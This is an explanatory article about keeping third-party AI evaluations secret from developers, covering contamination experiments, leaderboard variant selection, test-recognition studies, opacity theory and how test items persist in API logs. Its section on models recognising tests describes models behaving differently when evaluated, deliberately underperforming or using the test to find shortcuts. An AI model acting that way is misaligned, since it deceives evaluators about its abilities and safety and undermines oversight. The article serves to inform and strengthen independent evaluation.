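# Private third-party AI evaluations and keeping the test secret from the developer

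## What is a private third-party evaluation, and what is there to keep secret?

A third-party evaluation of an AI model is a test by a person or organization other than the developer, the company that built the model. The developer usually also operates the computers the model runs on. The evaluator may be a government institute, a non-profit, a university group or a commercial testing firm. The evaluation is private when the evaluator keeps all or part of the test secret from the public and, as far as possible, from the developer.

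Independent testing matters because developers have a stake in their own results. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of its first year of testing, lists among the main benefits of independent testing that someone without a conflict of interest checks what companies claim. But if the developer has already seen the questions, its model may do well because it has seen them before, and the evaluator's reputation then lends credibility to a score that doesn't show what the model can do.

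### How an ordinary test runs

Suppose an evaluator has written 500 questions on computer security and published none of them. Each question is an item, the usual word for one question, prompt or task in a test. The evaluator wants to try the items on a new model, but the developer offers that model only through its API (application programming interface), which lets outsiders' software send prompts to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's computers.

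The evaluator runs the test with a program called a harness. It takes an item, adds instructions, chooses settings such as how long the model may reason, and sends everything to the API. The developer's computers run the model on that text and return an answer. The harness records the answer, a grader (a piece of code, a person or another AI model) compares it with the answer key, and the harness combines the results into a score. A model's answers vary between attempts, so testers usually run each item several times. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls each attempt a trial. With ten trials per item, the 500 items become 5,000 requests, each containing a full item. If the item is a task for an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, the harness must also send back what each tool returned, so the developer's computers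 receive much of the test environment too.

The evaluator can keep the grading on its own machines, but it has to send the questions to the model. An API exposes those questions to the model's owner in plain text, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*.

The evaluator could keep its test secret if it had the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because it could then run the model itself. Some developers publish their weights, and an evaluator can easily test these open-weight models in secret by downloading them and running them on its own computers. Developers of proprietary models refuse to share their weights, which took a very large investment to produce and could be used for dangerous purposes. Trask and colleagues, most of them at Google or at the privacy-software organisation OpenMined, know of no case in which an outside evaluator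 received unencrypted weights of a frontier model to protect a test.

The arrangement can also be reversed, with the developer sending its model to the evaluator. Under *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme of the US standards agency NIST, developers submit models and NIST runs them on unseen data in its own closed environment. NIST planned to start in summer 2026 with three specialised subjects: quantum dots, genomics data and events in video. The programme is voluntary, so developers can choose not to hand over their models.

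How much of the model an evaluator can inspect is a separate matter from how much of the test the developer can see, although people easily run the two together. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access to the model into three depths:

- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
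- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the internals, for instance the probability that the model gave to each piece of its answer, and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data.
- **White-box access** opens the internals fully, including the activations (the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients (which show how a change in each weight would alter the result).

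Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues warn that sampling answers cannot efficiently cover the enormous range of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and products, and that developers grant anything more through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Deeper access improves the test but does not by itself keep it secret. A developer can offer even white-box tools through an interface to its own servers, and the 500 items would still arrive there.

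In the strict sense, a test set is private if the evaluator has never published its items or sent them to a developer's computers. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, uses "semi-private" for unpublished items that have gone to commercial APIs and may therefore have leaked. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that OpenAI's o3 model was tested on the semi-private ARC-AGI set, not the fully held-out one, because of this risk. The 500 items are private in the strict sense until the harness sends its first request.

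### What a developer could do with each part

The items are only one part of a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It defines the evaluation protocol as the full set of procedures in an evaluation: which items it includes, how the evaluator formats the prompts and queries the model, and how it scores the outputs. For secrecy, the protocol also has to include the timing of the test and what the evaluator is looking for, since a developer could exploit knowing either.

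| Part of the protocol | What it settles | What a developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The questions and tasks | Train the model on them or on close copies |
| Answer keys and rubrics | Which answers are right, and which points earn marks | Train on finished answers, or teach the model to mention whatever earns marks |
| Scoring rule | The metric, and how trials and items combine into one number | Improve the measured quality at the expense of others |
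| Prompt format and harness | The wording around the items, the tools, the permitted number of steps | Practise in that format, or recognise the test when it arrives |
| Sampling settings | Randomness of the answers, reasoning effort, number of trials | Tune the model to those settings, or pick out the test among other traffic |
| Timing | When the test runs | Serve a different version of the model on that day |
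| What is looked for | The ability or behaviour in question | Work on that area, or on how it appears in tests |

The damage in the first two rows is contamination, meaning that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. This can happen unintentionally, because stored prompts can end up in a later training run without anyone deciding to include them. Apart from any effect on scores, a good question about attacking a computer network may itself contain information that an attacker would want. Bucknall and colleagues count this as a second reason for keeping test sets closed.

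Knowing the scoring rule can help a developer even if it has never seen a test item. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose evaluator measures the true positive rate. For a classifier that flags dangerous messages, that is the share of dangerous messages it catches. A developer that knows this can make the classifier flag far more messages, including harmless ones. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100 per cent but be useless. Knowing how the evaluator combines repeated trials can also help. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task three times in four, and that the trials are independent. The chance of at least one success in three trials is 1 − 0.25³, about 98 per cent. The chance of three successes, which Anthropic works out in its guide, is 0.75³, about 42 per cent. A developer could train for variety if it knew that one success was enough, or for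 consistency if it knew that all three trials had to succeed, and the evaluator would see only the better result.

The harness, settings and timing matter mostly because a developer could use them to recognise a test. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in certain cars used the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect official tests, then changed the emission controls. An AI developer would not need such elaborate detection, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout. It could in principle serve one version to the evaluator and another to the public. The comparison illustrates this opportunity but does not establish that any AI developer has used it.

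When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's API, the developer receives the test items, prompt format, settings and timing. The evaluator can keep the answer keys and scoring rule private unless it uses a model from the same developer as its grader, because it then sends the key or rubric along with the answer. It is also hard for the evaluator to hide what it is looking for, because anyone who reads a few dozen questions on computer security can tell what the test is about.

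### Content and design

A test can work even if parts of it are public. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, want the content of a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) to be private and its design to be public. The content is the prompts or questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the procedure for turning results on single questions into an overall score. The design is the construct, meaning the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, and the evidence that the scores reflect that ability.

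Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American college admission test, as their model. The College Board keeps the questions in current use confidential but publishes the test's specifications, the reasons for them, and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. Outsiders can therefore dispute whether the SAT measures what it should without seeing the current questions. AI benchmarks vary in how much they disclose. Stanford's HELM publishes both its content and its design, while Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards keep their datasets closed and disclose little of their design beyond broad task categories. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that AI tests differ from the SAT in one respect. A student remembers some questions imperfectly, whereas an API call sends the complete question to a machine that can store it. They conclude that AI tests need stricter secrecy than school examinations.

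The evaluator with 500 items could use this division as a workable guide. It could make public which security skills the test covers, how experts wrote and checked the questions, and any evidence that high scorers also do well on real systems. It would keep the questions, the answer keys and the pass mark secret.

It is less clear whether scoring should be public or private. Truong and colleagues define the decision rule and the aggregation as private content, yet elsewhere they list scoring criteria among the things that a transparent design should disclose. Bucknall and colleagues, with their true positive rate in mind, see reasons to hide metrics and even methods. UK AISI wants to share enough for others to trust its results and for developers to fix what it finds, without revealing its full methodology, and it says it still has to work out the right amount with the companies. It is also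 unclear whether the harness, the sampling settings and the timing belong to the public or the private part. A reasonable reading is that the evaluator can publish the general character of the scoring (expert-written rubrics with partial marks, for example) and keep the exact rubric and thresholds secret.

### The mutual privacy problem

The evaluator and the developer both have secrets. Bucknall and colleagues call the resulting conflict the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. M is the model owner, here the developer, and E is the evaluator.

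- I_M and I_E are what each of them knows. The two sets may overlap.
- P_M is the part of I_M that the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and P_E is the part of I_E that the evaluator wants to keep from the developer.
- R_E is what the evaluator requires from the developer, so it lies within I_M. R_M is what the developer requires from the evaluator, and it lies within I_E.

A privacy problem exists if P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, meaning that the evaluator requires information the developer wants to hide. One also exists if P_E ∩ R_M is not empty, meaning that the developer requires information the evaluator wants to hide. The problem is mutual if both intersections are non-empty. (Bucknall and colleagues swap the two parties when they put the first condition into words, but the intended meaning is clear from the sets.) "Information" here includes access to a model or a dataset, knowledge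 of what the other side is doing, and assurances, such as a guarantee that a secret has stayed secret.

For the test with 500 items the sets might look like this:

| | Developer (M) | Evaluator (E) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows (I) | Weights, architecture, training data, safeguards, the version it is serving | The 500 items, keys, scoring rule, harness, its own security practices |
| Wants to keep private (P) | Weights, architecture, training data, details of the safeguards | The items, the keys, the exact scoring rule |
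| Requires from the other (R) | Assurance that the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits and protects what it learns | The exact version under test, access without safeguards, knowledge of whether the training data contain the items |

The last entry for the evaluator shows the conflict most plainly. To find out whether any of the 500 items are in the training data, someone has to compare the two. If the evaluator does it, the developer must open its training data, which are costly to assemble and may contain personal or copyrighted material. If the developer does it, the evaluator must hand over the items, which creates the exposure the check was meant to rule out. Other entries are easier to reconcile. For example, the evaluator needs to know that the version it tested is the version on sale. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an arbitrary identification number for each version would be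 enough, since it need not disclose anything about how the model works.

The developer may not need anything that the evaluator wants to hide, even though the definition treats the two parties symmetrically. Bucknall and colleagues concede that a developer may have no need to read the test items. It does need to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the simplest way to check is to watch the traffic, which consists of the items. If the developer could get that assurance another way, P_E ∩ R_M, the set of things the evaluator wants to hide and the developer requires, might well be empty, and the problem would no longer be mutual under the definition.

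The evaluator would still have to send its test items to the developer's computers, whether the developer wants them or not, because a model cannot answer a question it has not received. Bucknall and colleagues start from the aim that neither side should learn the other's private set, which for the evaluator means that P_E ∩ I_M stays empty. Once the harness has sent its first request, the evaluator can no longer confirm that this set is empty. Under the ordinary arrangement, it has only the developer's word. It can also ask for zero data retention, a contractual promise not to store the prompts after answering them, or for a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read.

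## What goes wrong when the developer knows the test?

If the developer keeps the evaluator's 500 items or works out how the evaluator scores them, the result can mislead in four ways, some of which require no dishonesty. The items can get into the training data by accident. The developer can train its model towards the items or the metric. It can test many variants and publish only the best score. Finally, the system can behave differently under test, either because the developer gives the evaluator a special version or because the model recognises the test. The table lists these last two cases separately because they have different requirements.

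| What happens | What it takes | Does anyone have to intend it? | Does hiding the items prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items enter the training data | Stored copies of the items | No | Yes |
| The developer trains towards the test | The items, the metric or a good idea of the subject | Yes, though the aim may be a better product | Only in part |
| The developer publishes the best of many variants | A score for each variant and a free choice of which to publish | No intent to mislead | No |
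| The developer serves a special version | The time of the test or the evaluator's account | Yes | No |
| The model recognises the test | Clues in the prompts | No | Probably not |

### Items in the training data

Truong and colleagues note that in 2023 GPT-4 solved all of ten older Codeforces programming problems but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older solutions. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, which found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined. Neither finding shows that a private test leaked, because published questions can enter a training set through any copy of the web. The findings also don't show how much a given amount of contamination raises a score.

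Researchers study contamination by deliberately training models on test sets. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) checked a statistical method for detecting contamination, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters (weights) trained on Wikipedia text mixed with known test sets. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues measured how contamination affects scores. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into ordinary web text. They trained a separate model for each combination of number of copies and model size, using five sizes from 34 million to 344 million parameters.

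With up to 10 copies of the test in their training data, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to the level of uncontaminated models at every size, which showed that the models had memorised the solutions and had not learned any mathematics.

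Loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the reference solutions, fell much sooner. With a single copy, almost all the models reached a lower loss than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate for unlimited training on clean text. That estimate extends a fitted curve far beyond the models they trained, but the comparison suggests that contamination begins well before it shows in the score.

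How much contamination distorts scores also depends on later training and the evaluator's settings. Extra training on fresh text weakened the effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate practice problems raised the scores of lightly contaminated models and lowered those of heavily contaminated ones, apparently because the latter forgot some of what they had memorised. Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores at low contamination and cut them by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination. When a model is reciting a long solution from memory, one randomly chosen wrong word can stop it from reproducing the rest.

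These numbers are hard to apply to a private test sent through an API. One hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens (word fragments), or 2 per cent of everything the largest model saw in training. A few hundred items in a developer's logs would be a far smaller share of a modern training set. The copies in the experiment also included solutions, whereas an evaluator that grades answers on its own machines sends only questions. On the other hand, ten trials per item leave ten copies of each question in the logs, and user prompts may end up in later stages of training, which use much less data. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that thresholds may shift in larger models. Their experiment shows that the effect exists and consists of memorisation, but an evaluator cannot use it to determine a safe number of copies.

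If the evaluator knew how many items had leaked, it could work out the effect on the score. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, *b* its accuracy on leaked items and *s* the share of items that leaked. Assuming that the leaked items are no easier than the rest, the measured score is:

(1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × *b*

If 100 of a test's 500 items have leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 40 per cent that answers 95 per cent of the leaked items correctly will score 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 95 = 51 per cent. That is a gain of 11 points, enough to beat an uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 50 per cent. A stronger model gains less from the same leak because it would have answered most of the leaked items correctly anyway. With a true accuracy of 80 per cent, it scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 95 = 83 per cent, a gain of 3 points. A leak like this therefore makes weak models look closer to strong ones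 than they are.

### Training towards the test

If a developer deliberately trains a model on the test items, the model memorises them as it would after accidental exposure, but faster, and with correct answers if the developer writes them. The developer can also train the model on similar material without using any test items.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested how much a model gains from training on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models whose names are hidden, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on three mixtures of examples, containing 0, 30 and 70 per cent Arena data, with the same training budget each time. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts similar to those on Arena. The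 win rate rose from 23.5 per cent without Arena data to 49.9 per cent with the 70 per cent mixture, while performance on other tasks improved little.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the experiment does not show a gain of that size on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores correlate closely with Arena ratings, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained towards one of the two. The experiment does show that training on data from the same source as a test can double a model's score on that test, though not that any developer trained this way.

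Training on Arena data helped with other prompts of the same kind, whereas the memorised MATH solutions were useless once the wording changed. An evaluator who hides its 500 security questions therefore prevents memorisation, but a developer who knows their style and subject can still prepare for them. Whether that counts as gaming is partly a matter of judgment. A developer may train on real users' questions just to serve those users better, and this raises the score whatever the motive.

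### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can raise its published score without seeing any test items if it can take the test several times and choose which result to report.

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants of a model, all with a true accuracy of exactly 50 per cent on the kind of question in the test, and publishes only the highest score. On 500 items, the standard error of a score (the typical size of its chance error) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 points. If the 27 errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest score is on average about 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The developer can expect to publish a score of about 54.5 per cent, a gain of 4.5 points, although no variant is better than the others.

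The gain is smaller if all the variants answer the same 500 items. Part of the chance error comes from the evaluator's choice of questions. If the questions happen to be easy, all 27 scores rise together, so picking the highest gains nothing from that luck. Suppose each variant has a 90 per cent chance of answering any item in one half of the test correctly, and a 10 per cent chance in the other half. The standard error from luck that differs between variants is then √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), about 1.3 points, and the best of 27 gains about 2.7 points. With ten trials per item, the gain falls below one point. If the variants gave identical answers to every item, the gain would be zero.

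The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the Arena by Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models there. They collected records of two million contests between 243 models. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including the Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. Developers could test these variants privately and did not have to publish all the scores. Different users judge each variant on different prompts, so the chance errors in Arena scores should be closer to independent than those on a fixed set of 500 items.

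How much Meta gained is unknown, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' final scores. They simulated the effect instead. Their summary box gives a gain of about 100 rating points from 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. These can't both describe the same simulation, because the gain grows with the number of variants. LMArena replies that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It calculates an advantage of around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. If the points work like chess ratings, a model with an 11-point advantage would be expected to win 51.6 per cent of contests against an otherwise equal opponent, and one with a 100-point advantage 64 per cent.

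Singh and colleagues also ran the experiment on LMArena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies that the difference is ordinary noise, since the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. Two copies are too few to measure the usual gain. In a second trial, two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of that difference may be real, and LMArena defends private testing as a way for developers to find their best model. Choosing a better variant is harmless, and the published score is misleading only to the extent that luck raised it.

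Fresh votes reduce the effect of that luck because they come in after the developer has made its choice. If the site keeps the old votes in the average, an 11-point error based on 3,000 votes falls by half after 3,000 more, and to about one point after 27,000 more. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's rules as of 30 April, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and withdraw them, but it marks a pre-release score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules that would require every score to be published and limit private variants, for example to three at a time.

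A private evaluator faces the same problem if a developer can send it one candidate model after another. Hiding the test items doesn't help, because the developer needs only the scores. The evaluator has to count the attempts and report them.

### When the model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation (413 did) or from real use (333 did). The models' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript receives a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, was between 0.76 and 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

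These figures show what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that fails when asked is unlikely to notice a test unprompted, though this assumes that the models answer honestly. The transcripts also introduced a bias. Every model that judged them rated conversations with a Claude model's answers as more likely to be real use, so part of the apparent skill may be a reaction to writing style.

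Some models say, unprompted, that they may be being tested. Li and colleagues cite the evaluator Apollo Research, which saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six models, a simple classifier using only the model's internal values could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

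It is harder to show that recognition changes behaviour. One approach is to build a model with a known reaction and test what triggers it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model with a marker, a distinctive output whose frequency depends on whether the prompt looks like a test. The marker became more frequent when the researchers added a statement that the scenario was an evaluation, and almost disappeared when they stated that it was not. A statement that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. This shows that such a reaction is possible and that a single sentence can control it, but not how often ordinary models react this way.

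With ordinary models, researchers have tried steering, which means altering the internal values that seem to represent "this is a test" and watching whether behaviour changes. It often does, but this doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the change. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the altered values may overlap with those that directly control refusals, in which case the model's behaviour could change even if recognition played no part.

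A model that recognises a test may score too high or too low. In a safety test, it may behave better than it would in use, or worse if it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a test of ability, it may deliberately underperform, or use the fact that it is being tested to find a shortcut to the answer.

Keeping a test secret from the developer would remove one possible way a model learns to recognize tests, since training on test items, or on prompts in the same format, could teach it what tests look like. Other causes would remain, because the prompt contains clues even if nobody at the company has read it. Li and colleagues used questions such as whether a conversation seemed to have arisen naturally and whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. An artificial scenario can fail on both counts the first time anyone uses it. Li and colleagues didn't compare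 secret tests with published ones, so it is unknown how much secrecy would help.

Secrecy may even make it harder to write a test that resembles real use, because the evaluator has to know what real use looks like and the developer has the best record of it. Li and colleagues took their real conversations from public sources and acknowledge that these probably don't match any one company's traffic. An evaluator worried that models will recognize its test might gain more from seeing a sample of the developer's traffic than from keeping its test items secret.

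### How far the Volkswagen comparison holds

Volkswagen no longer controlled a car after selling it, so the car's software had to detect official tests by itself.

An AI developer that wanted to deceive an evaluator could identify the test from the evaluator's contract, account and agreed dates, without reading any prompts, and swap the model for that account alone. Bucknall and colleagues see a commercial motive for such a swap, because the version that does best in an outside evaluation may not be the one most useful to customers. Heavier safeguards, for instance, might improve a safety score but annoy users.

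Cheating on an AI evaluation would also be harder to detect than cheating on a car emissions test. Software that cheats in a car is present in every car sold, where an investigator can examine it, whereas code on a developer's servers that changes a model's behavior during a test leaves its traces in the developer's own records. A regulator can also measure a car's emissions on an ordinary road. The nearest equivalent for an AI evaluator is to repeat some of the questions on the public service from an ordinary account under another name. That is possible only after release, and it sends those questions to the developer a second time.

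Hiding the test items does not stop a developer from substituting a different version of the model, because the developer can respond to the evaluator's account or the test date instead. The evaluator would have to hide those too, which it cannot do when it needs the developer's permission to access an unreleased model. In that case, it needs some proof of which version it tested. In 2025 Singh and colleagues noted that nothing guaranteed that the version on Arena's leaderboard matched the one available through the developer's API. Arena now requires a developer that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two turn out to differ, but someone has to notice the difference first.

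A model that recognises tests by itself is closer to the Volkswagen car, because the detection happens inside the product without the manufacturer's involvement. The main difference is that someone at Volkswagen had to write the detection software, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

### The theory of strategic opacity

Economists and computer scientists have used mathematical models to study how much evaluators should reveal when developers can adapt to a test they know. The answer depends on what the evaluator hides and on how developers respond.

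Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study a tester who announces a rule and candidates who then decide whether to game it. Each candidate has a single measurable feature *x*, such as an exam score, and the rule *f*(*x*) gives the probability of passing. Raising the feature from *x* to *x*′ costs *c*(*x*, *x*′), measured on a scale where passing for certain is worth 1. The crucial assumption is that raising it does not make the candidate any more qualified. A candidate games the rule whenever the gain exceeds the cost:

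*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) > *c*(*x*, *x*′)

In one of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100, candidates with a true score of 50 or more are qualified, and each extra point costs one third. Suppose there is one candidate at each score.

- **With a pass mark of 50**, the candidates at 48 and 49 can afford to reach it, so two unqualified people pass.
- **With a pass mark of 52**, the candidate at 49 would have to pay the full value of passing and doesn't bother. Nobody passes or fails wrongly, but the qualified candidates at 50 and 51 spend 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 unit of effort to reach the mark.
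- **With a random rule**, let the chance of passing be zero up to 48, one third at 49, two thirds at 50 and certain from 51. An extra point never gains more than it costs, so nobody games the rule. The candidate at 49 passes wrongly one time in three and the candidate at 50 fails wrongly one time in three, which makes 2/3 of an error on average.

Braverman and Garg judge a rule by its accuracy minus the effort that qualified candidates waste. By that standard, the random rule loses 2/3 of a unit and the best fixed pass mark loses a full unit. They also prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, the best random rule gives nobody a reason to game it.

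Candidates in this model know the odds but not the outcome of the draw. An AI evaluator could similarly publish how it draws items from a large pool and hide which ones it drew. This fits Truong and colleagues' recommendation to make the design public and keep the content private. Braverman and Garg reject full secrecy about the rule as impractical because some information leaks over time and people increasingly expect such rules to be open.

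The random rule works only if the tester can commit to the announced odds. Once nobody has gamed the test, the tester would get more accurate results by replacing the random rule with a pass mark of 50, and candidates who expect this will start gaming again. The law may also forbid treating identical candidates differently, which could be a problem for a regulator that uses a test to approve or reject models.

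Truong and colleagues also discuss a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in which the evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights for its measures, but keeps the choice secret. For an AI test, one set might give most of the weight to security skills and the other to biology. A developer that doesn't know which set will apply has to spread its effort over both subjects. This can work better than any scheme that discloses the weights if the developer knows more than the evaluator about where it can gain points with little effort, and if it is risk-averse, meaning it would accept a somewhat lower expected reward to avoid a bad result. A large company that can test again with its next model may not be risk-averse.

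Secrecy can also make a test worse. Truong and colleagues cite Ghalme and colleagues (2021), who calculate a "price of opacity", the accuracy a tester can lose by hiding its rule. Candidates adapt to what they guess the rule to be, and a tester who doesn't know their guesses cannot correct for this. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) add that groups of candidates can pool their results to infer a hidden rule, which disadvantages those with less information. A developer with 27 variants on a leaderboard learns more about what earns a high score than one with a single entry.

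The case for openness is strongest when effort aimed at the test also improves what the test is meant to measure, which Braverman and Garg's model assumes does not happen. Suppose an evaluator announces that it will check whether a model refuses to help with attacks on hospital networks. The developer may then train the model to refuse such requests in general, which is what the evaluator wants. If the evaluator also publishes its 500 prompts, the developer can train the model to refuse only those.

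## How does a test leak through the developer's own systems?

How far a test item spreads within the developer's systems depends on which features the evaluator uses, how it configures its account, and whether the developer's safety filters flag the question.

### The path of one item

Suppose one of the 500 items contains a page of server code and instructions for the model to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. The harness encrypts the request before sending it, so the operators of the networks that carry it can't read it.

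The encryption ends when the request reaches the service, and the first machine to read the item may not belong to the developer. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, states in its API documentation that it uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its dedicated US and European addresses. An evaluator can also reach some models through a cloud company. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the data processor, which handles the customer's data, is Amazon for Claude models on Bedrock and Google for those on Agent Platform, but Anthropic for those on Microsoft Foundry. An evaluator that tests Claude through Google's cloud may expose less to Anthropic, but it gives its items to Google, which develops the competing Gemini models.

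Automatic classifiers check the test item and the model's answer for signs of misuse. OpenAI checks every interaction this way, even for customers whose prompts it has promised not to keep, as it explains in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). No person has to read the item at this stage. But these classifiers are meant to catch requests for working exploits, so they are more likely to flag a security test than most customers' traffic. The most sensitive items may also stay on the developer's computers longest. Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but it keeps flagged ones for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*

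The model then reads the item, which has to be in readable form in the processor's memory. As it reads, it computes intermediate values that it needs to write its answer. Prompt caching saves these values so that the next request with the same opening runs faster, which helps when a harness sends every item ten times. OpenAI may keep the values in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the request. Anthropic holds them in memory for a limited time, along with cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from the text). A cache gives the developer's staff no text to read, and its contents are unlikely to end up in a training set.

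The logs matter more, along with whatever storage a feature needs in order to work. These are the two companies' standard periods:

| How the item arrives | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; the Responses interface also stores data for at least 30 days unless the harness turns this off | Up to 30 days |
| Batch of requests for later processing | Until the customer deletes it | 29 days |
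| Uploaded file | Until the customer deletes it or it expires | Until the customer deletes it or it expires |
| Files in a code-running tool on the developer's machines | Until the tool's container expires | Up to 30 days |
| Suspected misuse | Longer than 30 days where reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years |

For the first row, Anthropic's help page gives the 30-day limit, while its technical documentation says it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for certain models such as Claude Fable 5. Both can be true, since deleting content immediately also meets the 30-day limit, but a careful evaluator would plan for 30 days.

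A programmer at the evaluator can greatly change a test's exposure without noticing, just by choosing a different interface. OpenAI stores a test item only in its abuse logs if the harness uses the older Chat Completions interface, but stores a second copy by default if the harness uses Responses. OpenAI also offers a hosted evaluation service, where customers can set up their tests and graders on its computers, and it keeps that material until the customer deletes it.

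People may read some of what the classifiers flag. OpenAI mentions human review mainly when describing special arrangements for customers with reduced logging. One arrangement excludes these customers' content from human review unless the law requires it. Another lets staff read flagged content in cases of severe risk, and a reviewer would then see the complete test item and the model's attempt at it.

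### From the log to the training set

OpenAI and Anthropic don't train their models on API content by default. OpenAI has followed this rule since 1 March 2023, and Anthropic states the same default in *Is my data used for model training?*. The documented ways for this content to enter training require someone's consent, but the person who consents may not be thinking about the test.

A test can leak when an evaluator agrees to share data with the developer in exchange for free usage. Under OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, the owner of an organisation's account can agree to share traffic from all its projects or only some. In return, some organisations get up to a million free tokens a day on the larger eligible models. If each request and its answer came to 1,000 tokens, the 5,000 requests would take about five days of free usage,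 so the offer might tempt a university group with little money. Customers who share their evaluations through the hosted service can also run up to seven a week for free. OpenAI uses the shared data to measure model quality and to inform later evaluation and training, and it asks customers not to include confidential material.

A test can also leak through feedback buttons. If someone on the evaluator's staff marks an answer as bad, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Staff may also try out a draft item in a personal account. Since Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), users of its consumer plans can choose whether to allow training on their chats, and the evaluator doesn't control which setting its employees chose.

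A coding assistant could expose the answer key and scoring code as well as the test items. If an engineer uses one to write the harness and lets it read the project's files, those files go to the assistant's developer as prompts. Organisations can choose to share their traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for training, and Anthropic stores that shared traffic for up to two years.

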